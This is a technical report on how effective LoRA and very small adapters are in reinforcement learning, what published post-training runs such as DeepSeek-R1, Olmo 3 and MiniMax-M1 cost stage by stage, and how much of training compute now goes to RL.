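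Two setup choices may explain some of LoRA's earlier poor results. The original paper recommended adding adapters only to the attention layers, but Thinking Machines Lab got much better results by including the other large layers, which hold most of the weights. Even with about the same number of trained weights, adapters on the attention layers alone did worse than adapters on the other layers in an 8-billion-weight Llama model. The best learning rate for LoRA was also about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer* warns that people often keep the learning rate from full fine-tuning and conclude that LoRA works poorly.

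Even with these settings, LoRA's results worsened more than those of full fine-tuning as the batch grew in some of the supervised experiments, and raising the rank did not help. This could make LoRA harder to speed up, because increasing the batch size is one of the main ways to use more chips and finish sooner.

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods change the weight matrices in structurally different ways, even when the resulting models score equally. Two models that match on one test may therefore differ on another.

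### Why reinforcement learning may need so few trained weights

In Thinking Machines Lab's RL experiments, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. The main tests used maths problems and a Llama model rather than a Qwen model, because Qwen's pretraining had included data that improved its maths, which would make the effect of RL harder to see. In a larger test with Qwen3-8B and harder problems, the model again improved almost identically with full fine-tuning and with LoRA at every rank tested. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites an earlier study in which LoRA matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning in RL from human feedback.

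Thinking Machines Lab had expected this result because RL gives a model little information. In supervised fine-tuning, each token of an example provides about one bit on average. (A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) In the usual kind of RL, the model writes thousands of tokens and gets a single score, which provides about one bit if the answer is marked only right or wrong. With 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each, the scores provide at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for the Llama model has 3 million weights, which should be more than enough to store that information.

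Larger RL runs also provide little information relative to the size of the model. Thinking Machines Lab counts 5.3 million rollouts in the run that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, or about 5.3 million bits at one bit each. Epoch AI's earlier assumptions implied about 524 million rollouts for the same run, so its compute estimate was probably far too high. According to notes on Inkling by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, its developers collected more than 30 million rollouts. At one bit each, these would provide about 4 MB of information for a model with 975 billion weights, although some of Inkling's training used scores with more than two possible values.

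This argument limits how much a model can learn from the scores, but it does not establish that a small adapter can represent what the model learns, because a few bits of feedback might require a complicated change to the weights. The argument also applies only to methods that learn from one score per attempt, and an attempt provides no information if the model always fails.

Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, found that small adapters can work well but that LoRA is less reliable than these results suggest. They used RL to train Qwen3-8B on very hard maths problems. A rank-1 adapter reached 79 per cent accuracy and full fine-tuning 77 per cent, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Rank 64 reached 73 per cent, but at rank 128 accuracy fell to under 5 per cent. Thinking Machines Lab, which had tuned the learning rate for each rank, had seen no such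 collapse with the same model. Kazakov and Javat used the same settings throughout, so the collapse may be due more to those settings than to LoRA.

They also found that LoRA fell behind full fine-tuning on logic puzzles. After training on the puzzles, Qwen3-8B solved 12 per cent of the test set with rank-8 LoRA and 19 per cent with full fine-tuning, in a single run of each. Another kind of adapter, QuanTA, reached 21 per cent with only 35 million trained weights, so the puzzles did not require changes to all 8 billion. LoRA's weakness seems to have come from the form of its update rather than the small number of trained weights.

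### Training thirteen numbers

Even at rank 1, LoRA needs millions of trained weights for a model of this size. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced TinyLoRA, which can work with a single one. It replaces *W* with

*W*′ = *W* + *U*Σ(*v*₁*P*₁ + … + *v*ₖ*P*ₖ)*V*ᵀ.

*U*, Σ and *V* come from *W* and describe the few directions in which *W* has the strongest effect. Each *P* is a small random matrix that mixes those directions. Training leaves all of these fixed and changes only the numbers *v*₁ to *v*ₖ. If every layer shares the same numbers, the whole model has *k* trained weights.

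RL on an adapter with 13 trained weights, which take up 26 bytes, raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 76 to 91 per cent. With 120 weights, it reached 95 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning with the same numbers of weights reached only 83 and 84 per cent. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning uses up the adapter's capacity because it has to copy everything in an example, including wording irrelevant to solving the problem. RL uses the score to separate what matters from the rest.

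The same paper also lists a higher starting accuracy on GSM8K, 88 per cent, taken from earlier work by other researchers. From that baseline, training 13 weights added less than four percentage points, a less impressive gain. The two starting figures could differ because of the prompt or answer format. If so, much of the larger gain may have come from learning how to present an answer.

Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, tested a slightly simplified TinyLoRA on ten models. The method worked on the Qwen2.5-7B base model, but much less well than ordinary LoRA. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, its accuracy rose by:

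- 6.9 points with 4 trained weights
- 16.9 points with 256
- 28.5 points with LoRA at rank 32, which trained 81 million.

Even LoRA gained only 2.9 points on the Instruct version, which Morris and colleagues used for their main result. In that earlier paper, the same model gained 10 points on MATH-500 with 13 trained weights. The two teams tested the models differently, but the gap is another reason to suspect that the earlier paper's starting score was too low.

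The results were also weak outside the Qwen family, with Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B gaining at most 1.9 points from up to four trained weights. Morris and colleagues had similarly found that Llama models needed about ten times as many trained weights as Qwen models for the same performance. They mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. They theorize that the model already has the knowledge it needs and that RL mostly changes its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. They tested only maths, so their results don't show that 13 trained weights would be enough to improve a model's writing or scientific work.

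Training so few weights does not by itself reduce the computation for RL by much, because the model still has to generate rollouts and training still has to backpropagate through the frozen weights. But it does make other methods possible, including one from Kulkarni and colleagues that needs no backward pass. Their program tries one set of values for the trained weights, measures how many problems the model solves, and uses all the results to choose the next set. With up to four trained weights, this did about as well as RL or better, using 30 per cent of the training arithmetic, but with 64 or more it did worse.

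### What a small update can hold

Changing a model's style takes very little training. To demonstrate Tinker, Thinking Machines Lab asked Inkling to fine-tune itself to avoid the letter "e". Inkling wrote the training job, ran it and evaluated the result in about 27 minutes, with 96 updates to the adapter. So an AI can already carry out the whole process of giving itself new weights in less than half an hour. But Inkling could already use plenty of words without an "e", and the test gave full marks to any answer that avoided the letter, regardless of quality. The change is not a material improvement for the training-time premise, because it does not make the AI better at improving AI.

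A small update can also bring out a skill that the model nearly has, which could be a material improvement. The Qwen results are the best evidence for this, and they count against the premise's second claim, that materially better weights require a run on the scale of pretraining. But the results depend heavily on the base model. On Kazakov and Javat's very hard maths problems, Llama 3.1-8B scored below 4 per cent with every adapter they tried, while Qwen3-8B scored above 80 per cent with the best ones. Qwen3-8B was pretrained on more than twice as many tokens, though the models differ in other ways too. Kazakov and Javat did not try full fine-tuning on the Llama model, so its failure could be due to the adapters, but it seems more likely that the base model lacked the ability.

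An adapter needs more weights to learn new knowledge. Thinking Machines Lab cites an estimate that a network can store about two bits per weight after long training. A rank-32 adapter for an 8-billion-weight Llama model has about 87 million weights, so it could hold roughly 175 million bits. If the accounting firm has 50,000 pages of tax law, or about 35 million tokens, memorising all of it at one bit per token would take only a fifth of that space. A rank-1 adapter would be much too small to hold it all. The *LoRA Primer* gives a similar answer with its rule of thumb that there should be at least as many trained weights as tokens for the model to learn.

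An adapter can therefore store the contents of a specialist library, but not as much knowledge as a model learns in pretraining. By the same estimate, the full Llama model can store about 90 times as much as its rank-32 adapter. A developer can raise the rank or train all the weights to store more, but the model still has to process the text. Training Inkling on a trillion new tokens would cost $5.6 million at Tinker's price, and LoRA would remove only about a third of the arithmetic of training all the weights.

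## What have published training runs cost, stage by stage?

A developer preparing a new model for release does far more post-training than an accounting firm that fine-tunes one for its own use. Few developers publish the cost of this post-training, and some publish only a total for all stages. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists 2.1 million GPU-hours for OpenAI's gpt-oss and about 6 million for Apertus-70B, an open Swiss model, but neither figure shows how much went to pretraining.

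Several technical reports give more detail. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives GPU-hours for V3, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives them for the reasoning models DeepSeek built on V3. *Olmo 3* includes a timeline of the whole training process, and *MiniMax-M1* (2025) gives the price of one large RL run by the Chinese company MiniMax. *EngGPT2* (2026) and *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) cover projects with smaller budgets. The first project trained a model from scratch, and the second adapted existing models to Cantonese.

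| Model | Stage | Chips | Time | GPU-hours | Share of main pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Pretraining | 2,048 H800 | 54 days | 2,664,000 | 100% |
| | Context extension | – | – | 119,000 | 4.5% |
| | Post-training | – | – | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RL on V3's base model | 512 H800 | 8.3 days | 101,000 | 3.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Creating fine-tuning data | – | – | 5,000 | 0.2% |
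| | Post-training of V3's base model | 512 H800 | 3.3 days | 41,000 | 1.5% |
| Olmo 3 32B | Main pretraining | 512, then 1,024 H100 | 44.5 days | 977,000 | 100% |
| | Mid-training and context extension | 1,024 H100 | 2.5 days | 61,000 | 6% |
| | Post-training | up to 1,024 H100 | 9 days | at most 221,000 | at most 23% |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Further RL | 224 H100 | 21 days | 113,000 | 12% |
| MiniMax-M1 | RL | 512 H800 | 3 weeks | 258,000 | – |
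| EngGPT2 | Pretraining | A100 | – | 235,000 | 100% |
| | Mid-training and context extension | 64 to 512 A100 | about 8 days | 14,000 | 6% |
| | Post-training | – | – | 4,000 | 1.7% |
| CantoneseLLM v2 (two sizes) | All stages before RL | – | – | 327 | – |
| | RL | – | – | 1,697 | – |

Where a developer reported only the number of chips and the days of training, the GPU-hours are calculated by multiplying the two. Mid-training and context extension continue next-token training after the main run. Mid-training uses a smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts, and context extension uses long documents. An A100 has less than a third of the peak speed of an H800, so the GPU-hours are not comparable across all the models, and each stage's share of the total is a better guide.

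### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

Training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours in total, or $5.576 million at DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. Post-training cost only $10,000 of that and would have taken less than two and a half hours on all 2,048 chips. Even context extension, which trained V3 to handle texts of up to 128,000 tokens, used 24 times as many GPU-hours as post-training.

V3's post-training was so cheap partly because DeepSeek already had a model in its R1 series that reasoned at length. DeepSeek passed some of that ability to V3 through distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. The 5,000 GPU-hours almost certainly exclude the RL that produced the R1-series model, since RL for R1-Zero alone took 20 times as many.

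R1-Zero is what DeepSeek got by applying RL directly to V3's base model, with no supervised fine-tuning first. It reasoned well but was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek started again from the base model and alternated between fine-tuning and RL. Each model trained on 512 H800s, R1-Zero for about 198 hours and R1 for about 80. Creating the fine-tuning data took another 5,000 GPU-hours. The total was 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000, about 5 per cent of V3's total. (Some reports mention 648 chips, which is a misprint of 64 × 8. With 648 chips, R1-Zero would have needed 128,000 GPU-hours, but DeepSeek lists 101,000.)

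Turning V3's base model into R1-Zero and R1 cost $294,000. Training the base model as well brings the total to about $5.9 million.

Together the two runs took 278 hours, or almost 12 days. They used a twentieth of the GPU-hours of V3's pretraining but took a fifth as long, because DeepSeek ran them on a quarter as many chips. According to the published settings for R1-Zero, DeepSeek made 10,400 updates to the weights, each based on 512 rollouts (16 attempts at each of 32 questions). The model generated 8,192 rollouts at a time, which were divided among 16 updates. The run therefore had 650 rounds of generation, each taking about 18 minutes including its updates. *SortedRL* reports a similar 15–20 minutes per round for generation with a smaller reasoning model.

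A rollout could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and DeepSeek doubled the limit for the last fifth of the run. At 50 tokens per second, generating 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes. If DeepSeek had waited that long before every update, training R1-Zero would have taken about 79 days, longer than V3's pretraining. DeepSeek avoided this by training on slightly outdated rollouts.

R1's 80 hours of training may matter more for the training-time premise than the combined figure does, because DeepSeek could produce a new reasoning model in about that time once it had a base model, a method and the data. If better reasoning makes a model noticeably more useful for AI research, R1 is a counterexample to the claim that materially better weights require a run on the scale of pretraining.

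### Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI published elapsed time for the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3, which includes crashes, restarts and evaluation. About 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the first finished reasoning model. At $2 per GPU-hour, the project's cluster of 1,024 H100s would cost $2.75 million for that period.

Base training took 47 days. The main run, on 5.5 trillion tokens, used 512 chips for 9.5 days and 1,024 for another 35 days. Mid-training, in which the developers did two runs side by side and merged the resulting weights, took a day and a half. Context extension took one more day.

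Post-training took the remaining nine days, often using only part of the cluster. Supervised fine-tuning took two of those days. The developers did not know the best learning rate, so they tried four at once, each on 256 chips for 36 hours, and then spent 12 hours on evaluation and merging. Each run used about 9,200 GPU-hours, for a total of about 37,000. The next stage was preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of answers, one better than the other. Trying all the learning rates took about 18 hours, but the stage took several days because the cluster was unstable. The final RL runs lasted about five days, including at least one lost to similar problems.

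After releasing the model, they continued their best RL run for another 21 days on 224 chips, which produced Olmo 3.1 Think. This took

21 × 24 × 224 ≈ 113,000 GPU-hours,

or 12 per cent of the 977,000 in the main pretraining run. In elapsed time, though, it took almost half as long as the main run.

With perfect scaling, all 1,024 chips would have finished the same work in less than five days. In practice they would have saved much less time, because extra chips do little to shorten the longest rollouts. Running RL on a fifth of the cluster for three weeks therefore made sense, since it left 800 chips for other work.

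The developers also chose, in part, to let the run last 21 days. It started from a model that was already good enough to release, so they could have stopped at any time and kept the best checkpoint. They continued because the model was still improving. A three-week RL run therefore supports the premise less strongly than a three-week pretraining run would.

Published totals can easily omit a training stage. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists Olmo 3.1 at about 1.376 million GPU-hours and $2.75 million, but those figures cover only the first 56 days. They leave out the three weeks of RL that distinguish Olmo 3.1 from Olmo 3. Including that RL adds 8 per cent to the GPU-hours.

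### From 16 hours to three weeks

MiniMax spent three weeks and $534,700 on RL for M1, using 512 H800s. If the GPUs ran 24 hours a day, that is 258,000 GPU-hours at about $2.07 each, so the cost seems to cover only GPU rental.

It also covers only the last stage. M1 is based on an earlier MiniMax model, which the company first trained on another 7.5 trillion tokens, about half as many as V3's entire pretraining used. M1 uses 45.9 billion weights per token. If utilisation was 35 per cent, as in V3's pretraining, this continued pretraining would have taken about 1.7 million GPU-hours and cost $3.3 million, over six times as much as the RL. This estimate is rough, but RL would be the larger expense only if the estimate were very wrong.

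M1's RL might have taken much longer with ordinary methods. Most of the model's layers use a form of attention that takes less computation, so at a length of 100,000 tokens it needs about a quarter of the arithmetic that R1 does. MiniMax also developed a new RL method, which reached the same score as an earlier method with half as many updates in a test on a different model.

*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes RL on a model that uses 12 billion of its 106 billion weights per token. The run used 60 nodes of eight H200 GPUs each, 44 to generate rollouts and 16 to train. Each update used 16 attempts at each of 256 problems, with up to 65,536 tokens per attempt, and took about 25 minutes, or about 58 updates a day. One update therefore used about 200 GPU-hours, which would cost about $400 at $2 per GPU-hour.

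The system kept updates to 25 minutes partly by replacing the model's weights while rollouts were in progress, so the beginning and end of one rollout could come from different versions of the model. Without this, an update took more than twice as long. The system also started a new group of rollouts as soon as an old one finished. Senghaas and colleagues did all their fine-tuning, RL and comparison runs over two months on 512 chips, but did not report how much of that time each took. The scores were still rising when they stopped training.

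RL can also be much faster. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), a study of RL for coding, includes runs with 32-billion-weight models on 256 H100s. A run of 8,000 updates on reasoning problems took about 44 hours, or 11,000 GPU-hours, and a run of 4,000 updates on longer coding tasks with tools took about 16 hours. Supervised fine-tuning on the same chips took less than an hour. An update in the 44-hour run took 20 seconds on average, compared with 69 seconds for R1-Zero and 1,500 for INTELLECT-3. Readers therefore can't estimate a run's length well from the number of updates unless the developer also gives the number and length of the rollouts.

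The CantoneseLLM project had the same range within its own training. Its first RL stage had 150 updates and took only 33 GPU-hours for the larger model, which has 30 billion weights. The second had 300 updates and took 76 hours on 16 GPUs, or 1,223 GPU-hours. A typical update in the second stage took 15 minutes, and generation accounted for 87 per cent of that. The average rollout had about 3,700 tokens, but a few reached the limit of 16,384 and took up most of the time.

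Across both model sizes, RL used five times as many GPU-hours as continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning combined. The shares for DeepSeek and Olmo are small by comparison, but the CantoneseLLM developers started from models that someone else had pretrained, so their total excludes the most expensive stage. For developers who do the same, RL may well be the main cost of a new model.

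EngGPT2 has one of the smallest shares of post-training, which took 1.7 per cent as many GPU-hours as pretraining and 0.65 per cent as much arithmetic. The two figures differ because chip utilisation was 21 per cent in pretraining but averaged about 8 per cent in post-training. Utilisation was also 8 per cent in mid-training, where the model does not write rollouts, so RL is not the only stage that can use chips poorly. Developers have less reason to spend weeks optimising their software for a short stage.

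It may become harder to say what counts as "the RL run". *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a separate specialist for each area, such as maths, coding, tool use and instruction following. Each specialist goes through its own supervised fine-tuning and RL. DeepSeek then trains a single model to imitate the specialists, using text that the single model writes itself. The total cost rises with the number of specialists, but the elapsed time need not, because they can all train at once if DeepSeek has enough chips. Judging by tokens and active weights, pretraining V4-Pro, the larger version, took almost three times as much compute as pretraining V3, so an RL run of R1's size would be a much smaller share of the total.

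### What the published figures omit

DeepSeek warns that V3's $5.576 million excludes earlier research and test runs, and nearly every figure in the table has similar omissions. For the training-time premise, it matters whether the omitted work also delays the next model, since some of it uses a lot of compute but takes hardly any time.

A sweep, in which developers try several settings and keep the best, uses more compute than a single run but doesn't necessarily take longer. Olmo 3's four fine-tuning runs used four times as much compute as one, but they ran at the same time and took the same 36 hours. The 44-hour run in *Correctness vs Efficiency* was one of six with different settings, which together used 67,584 GPU-hours. Running all six one after another on 256 chips would take 11 days, but running them at the same time on 1,536 chips would take less than two. A developer that publishes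 only the winning run therefore leaves out most of the compute the sweep used.

Failed runs take both money and time. The CantoneseLLM developers, unusually, report theirs, which added 775 GPU-hours to the RL stage, an increase of 46 per cent. RL failures can be expensive because a run may train for several days before it collapses. Senghaas and colleagues trace such collapses to a mismatch between the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them. The two can give different probabilities for the same token, even with identical weights, and the mismatch can build up until the run fails.

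Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) describe a less obvious failure in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*. Their company, Gnani.AI, adapted an Nvidia model to eight Indian languages and added 32,000 new tokens for Indian scripts. The team wanted to train only the weights for the new tokens at first, but the optimiser also shrank the weights for the old tokens slightly at every update. Over 8,000 updates, the old weights drifted by about 4 per cent, and the model's score on a common-sense test fell from 79 per cent to 34, not far above guessing. The team had to fix the training program so that it restored the old weights after every update.

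Their later RL run finished normally and improved the model's maths and science, but it had an unwanted side effect. The training scores did not depend on the language of the answers, and on one test of questions about Indian-language passages, the share of answers in English rose from 9 to 92 per cent. Raj and colleagues ran a separate RL experiment to test a remedy. A GPU-hour figure for the released model's RL run would not include that experiment, although another developer who wanted to avoid the side effect would need to do something similar.

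Data can be another hidden expense. DeepSeek counted 5,000 GPU-hours for creating R1's fine-tuning data, but many developers use examples that others have already paid to generate. Senghaas and colleagues used about 217 billion tokens from public datasets in the first fine-tuning stage of INTELLECT-3, including reasoning written by a later version of R1. Generating all of these tokens with a DeepSeek model would take about 22,000 GPU-hours at the speed LMSYS measured (22,300 tokens per second on eight chips), not counting any answers that the datasets' creators discarded.

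RL also needs tasks and a way to score them. For INTELLECT-3, the team used 21,200 maths problems, 8,600 programming problems and 29,300 science problems, along with puzzles, web searches and repairs to real software. Before RL started, they had a small model try each maths problem eight times to measure its difficulty, about 170,000 attempts in total. To check programs safely, they ran more than 4,000 sandboxes (isolated computing environments) at once, and they stored over 20,000 prepared copies of software projects. Most of this runs on ordinary processors rather than AI chips, so GPU-hours don't include it, nor do they include the work of building and testing the tasks. Developers can reuse the tasks for later models, so building them delays the first RL run more than later ones.

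Evaluation takes time between stages. The Olmo developers report that evaluation used a larger share of compute in post-training than in pretraining, partly because reasoning models write long answers to test questions. After 36 hours of supervised fine-tuning, evaluating and merging the candidates took another 12, so a quarter of the two-day stage involved no training. More chips can shorten evaluation, but the developers can't compare complete results until the last answer is finished.

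Much of the earlier research also takes place on smaller models. The Olmo team developed its methods on models with 7 billion weights or fewer before applying them to the 32-billion version. DeepSeek first tested R1's approach on a model with 30 billion weights, using A100 chips, and the $294,000 does not include those tests. A developer that already knows the methods can skip many of these experiments.

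### Final runs as a share of research spending

Denain and Wu, whose assumptions about utilisation appeared earlier, tried to measure how much of a company's research and development compute goes to final training runs, meaning those that produce released models. Their estimates are:

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
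| MiniMax (Q4 2024 to Q3 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai, another Chinese AI company, come from documents they published before selling shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. The OpenAI figures come from an earlier Epoch AI estimate. The rest of the money went to experiments, generating data, unreleased models and other research.

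Neither Chinese company disclosed what its final runs cost, so Denain and Wu estimated the costs from the compute used to train the companies' released models. They matched each spending period with models released one quarter later, because companies pay for a model's development months before its release. They converted FLOP into dollars by assuming rents of roughly $1.50–3.00 per GPU-hour and a range of utilisation rates. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values drawn from these ranges to see how much the result depended on them. In each repetition, all the models shared the same rent and the same assumption about utilisation, so an error in either would shift every model's estimated cost in the same direction. For example, if real utilisation was half of what they assumed, the final runs cost twice as much as estimated.

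MiniMax's share is especially uncertain because of Hailuo 02, a video model. Denain and Wu estimate that it cost between $5 million and $51 million to train (90 per cent interval). Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent, with an interval of 6.4 to 23.5 per cent. The 12 per cent figure is a lower bound, because the calculation removes the cost of training Hailuo but not the cost of the research for it. Z.ai's total includes compute bought from other companies but not spending on its own hardware, so its real share could be lower than 12.3 per cent.

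The estimates also measure spending rather than computation. Experiments often leave chips idle while researchers fix errors or wait for the next job, so final runs probably make up a larger share of the FLOP than of the money.

Even with these uncertainties, all three companies seem to have spent most of their money on things other than final runs. MiniMax's $534,700 for M1's RL is 0.4 per cent of its $141 million. These shares can't be used to calculate the full cost of M1 or R1, though. Dividing R1's $294,000 by Z.ai's share, 0.123, gives $2.4 million, but DeepSeek may not spend its money as Z.ai does, and none of the three estimates separates research on RL from research on pretraining. Much of the research also serves more than one model, because a company can reuse what it has learned about RL in its next run.

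Denain and Wu suggest that a company behind the leaders could need less experimentation because it can copy what works. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's share does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question. By the same reasoning, a developer that reuses its own method on a new base model or with better tasks may spend little more than the cost of the final run on its next model. A model that depends on a new method could need many experiments first, even if its final run is short.

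## How much of training compute now goes to reinforcement learning?

Several developers have put far more compute into RL since DeepSeek spent $294,000 on R1-Zero and R1, but few have published exact amounts. Some of the best-known figures were read off charts, and others are outsiders' estimates.

The figures also use different baselines. If RL takes as much compute as pretraining, it is 100 per cent of pretraining compute but 50 per cent of the total. The table converts every figure to a share of the total (pretraining plus all later stages). Composer is a series of coding models from Cursor, which makes AI coding tools.

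| Model | Released | What the figure counts | Share of total | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | late 2024 | RL | about 1% | illustrative guess |
| o3 | April 2025 | RL | about 9% | tenfold rise read from a chart, applied to the guess for o1 |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 2025 | RL | under 1% | estimate from disclosed GPU-hours |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | Post-training | under 5% | outside estimate |
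| Grok 4 | July 2025 | RL | about 50% | read from a chart |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Post-training | over 9% | disclosed |
| Composer 1.5 | early 2026 | Post-training | over 50% | company statement, reported second-hand |
| Composer 2 | March 2026 | All of Cursor's training | about 75% | employee's statement |
| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | All of Cursor's training | 85% | disclosed |

The highest figures are the most recent, but they also count the most kinds of training.

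### From o1 to o3

When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it published a chart of the model's maths scores against RL compute but left out the absolute amounts of compute. In November 2025, Toby Ord suggested in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that RL had added something like 1 per cent to the training compute of the first reasoning models. This is an order-of-magnitude guess that nobody outside OpenAI can check.

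There is better evidence for the increase from o1 to o3. At the launch of o3 in April 2025, OpenAI showed a chart in which the finished o3 had ten times the training compute of the finished o1. The presenters did not say which compute they meant, but Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* argues that it was almost certainly RL compute. The earliest version of o1 on the chart had a ten-thousandth of o3's compute but scored about 25 per cent on AIME, a difficult maths competition. If that compute had included pretraining, the model would probably have failed almost every problem.

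The tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to o3 is not enough to work out RL's share of training compute, which also depends on how much RL compute o1 used. In Ord's example, o1's RL used 1 per cent as much compute as its pretraining and o3's used 10 per cent, but if o1's used 0.1 per cent, o3's used only 1 per cent.

To estimate the absolute level of RL compute, Epoch AI looked at models whose developers had published more details. One was DeepSeek-R1, which scored about as well as o1, but Epoch AI relied on its own earlier estimate of R1's RL compute, which was probably far too high. Two other reasoning models used very little RL compute compared with pretraining. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used 140,000 H100-hours of RL, which Epoch AI converted to less than 1 per cent of the pretraining compute of the Llama model it came from. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning made 90 updates, each from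 eight attempts at 64 problems, and its RL used less than 0.01 per cent of pretraining compute.

Distillation partly explains the low RL shares, as it does V3's cheap post-training. Nvidia used examples from R1, and Microsoft used examples from OpenAI's o3-mini, so a low RL share may only mean that another developer did the RL.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on RL. In a passage that Epoch AI quotes, he expected companies to raise this spending quickly to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. Epoch AI calculated that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it could match the largest training runs within about a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, which was increasing about fourfold a year at the time of the analysis.

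### The Grok 4 chart

xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 with a chart that divided the training compute of its recent models into pretraining and RL. The two parts look equal for Grok 4, which Ord takes as a sign that RL had caught up with pretraining. Consistent with the chart, xAI said that Grok 4 used ten times as much RL compute as Grok 3, according to The Information.

The chart shows about the same amount of pretraining for both models. RL would then have been a tenth of pretraining for Grok 3, and total training compute would have grown by only 1.8 times from Grok 3 to Grok 4. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* conflicts with the chart, reporting that Grok 4's entire training took more than ten times as much processing power as Grok 3's. It also noted that xAI had not yet published a model card, where developers usually describe a model and its training.

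It is unclear whether the chart measures arithmetic or chip time. The difference matters because an RL FLOP takes about 2.3 to 7 times as much chip time as a pretraining FLOP, depending on which of Denain and Wu's utilisation ranges is right. If RL and pretraining took equal chip time, RL accounted for between 12 and 30 per cent of the arithmetic. If they used equal arithmetic, RL accounted for between 70 and 88 per cent of the chip time.

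In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated that all of Grok 4's training took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. Both figures are uncertain because Epoch relied on xAI's public statements, which were often vague. If half of the chip time went to RL, that stage took 123 million H100-hours and cost about $245 million, more than 800 times as much as R1-Zero and R1 together. RL would have lasted at least 26 days on the 200,000 chips that xAI had.

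### DeepSeek and the other large developers

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) states that DeepSeek's post-training budget was more than 10 per cent of the pretraining cost, compared with 0.2 per cent for V3 and about 5 per cent for R1-Zero and R1 combined. The budget covers all post-training, so RL alone may be below 10 per cent. The paper does not specify which pretraining run DeepSeek used for the comparison. If it was V3's, the budget was at least 266,000 GPU-hours, or $533,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, almost twice what R1-Zero and R1 took together.

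Much of this probably went into RL for the separate specialist models that DeepSeek trained in six areas, as it later did for V4. The final model learned from examples the specialists generated and performed only slightly worse than they did. Thousands of further RL updates effectively closed the gap.

DeepSeek also continued pretraining the base model on another 946 billion tokens, 6 per cent as many as in V3's original pretraining, mainly to adapt it to a form of attention that uses less compute. Counting everything after V3's pretraining as "later training" would therefore give a higher figure than DeepSeek's for the same amount of RL.

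The same paper argues that developers of open models had spent too little on post-training, which held those models back on hard tasks. Estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis partly support this. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) put post-training at about 5 per cent of pretraining compute for Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, but also at under 5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is not an open model. They thought Google had increased post-training for Gemini 3 but still spent little on it compared with other leading companies.

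Ord had written two months earlier that RL compute at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic probably did not quite match pretraining compute yet, but was not far off. For Google, this is hard to reconcile with Kourabi and Patel's estimate, and neither source gives enough detail to show which is closer. There is somewhat more evidence for Ord's view of OpenAI. After a tenfold increase in RL, o3 could match o1's scores with about a third as many tokens. GPT-5 could do the same relative to o3, so Ord inferred that OpenAI might have increased RL about tenfold again. If so, and if o3's RL used a tenth as much compute as pretraining, GPT-5's RL would have used roughly as much as pretraining.

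This evidence does not show what share of training compute went to reinforcement learning for any OpenAI or Anthropic model. OpenAI's charts give relative increases, and Amodei's remark was about the industry as a whole. Ord noted that companies often treat the training curves of their best models as confidential.

Work has also shifted toward RL at Scale AI, which supplies training data to several large developers. Its head of product for agents told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that more than half of its training work involved RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months before. This share reflects what customers order from one supplier and may not match how they divide their compute, because pretraining uses a great deal of compute but needs few specially written tasks.

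### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor's models have the largest published shares of training compute used for reinforcement learning. Cursor built its early Composer models on existing base models, so it could put its own compute into later training.

Cursor built Composer 1.5 from the same pretrained model as Composer 1, but with 20 times as much RL, according to Plushcap's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, a summary of the company's announcement. Digital Applied, a company blog, adds that post-training took more compute than pretraining the base model. If nearly all of that post-training was RL, Composer 1's RL used at least about 5 per cent as much compute as pretraining, because Composer 1.5 had 20 times as much RL. The later Composer models also had a large amount of continued pretraining, so Composer 1.5 is the best evidence in the series that RL itself can exceed pretraining. But both accounts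 are second-hand, and neither gives the size of the base model.

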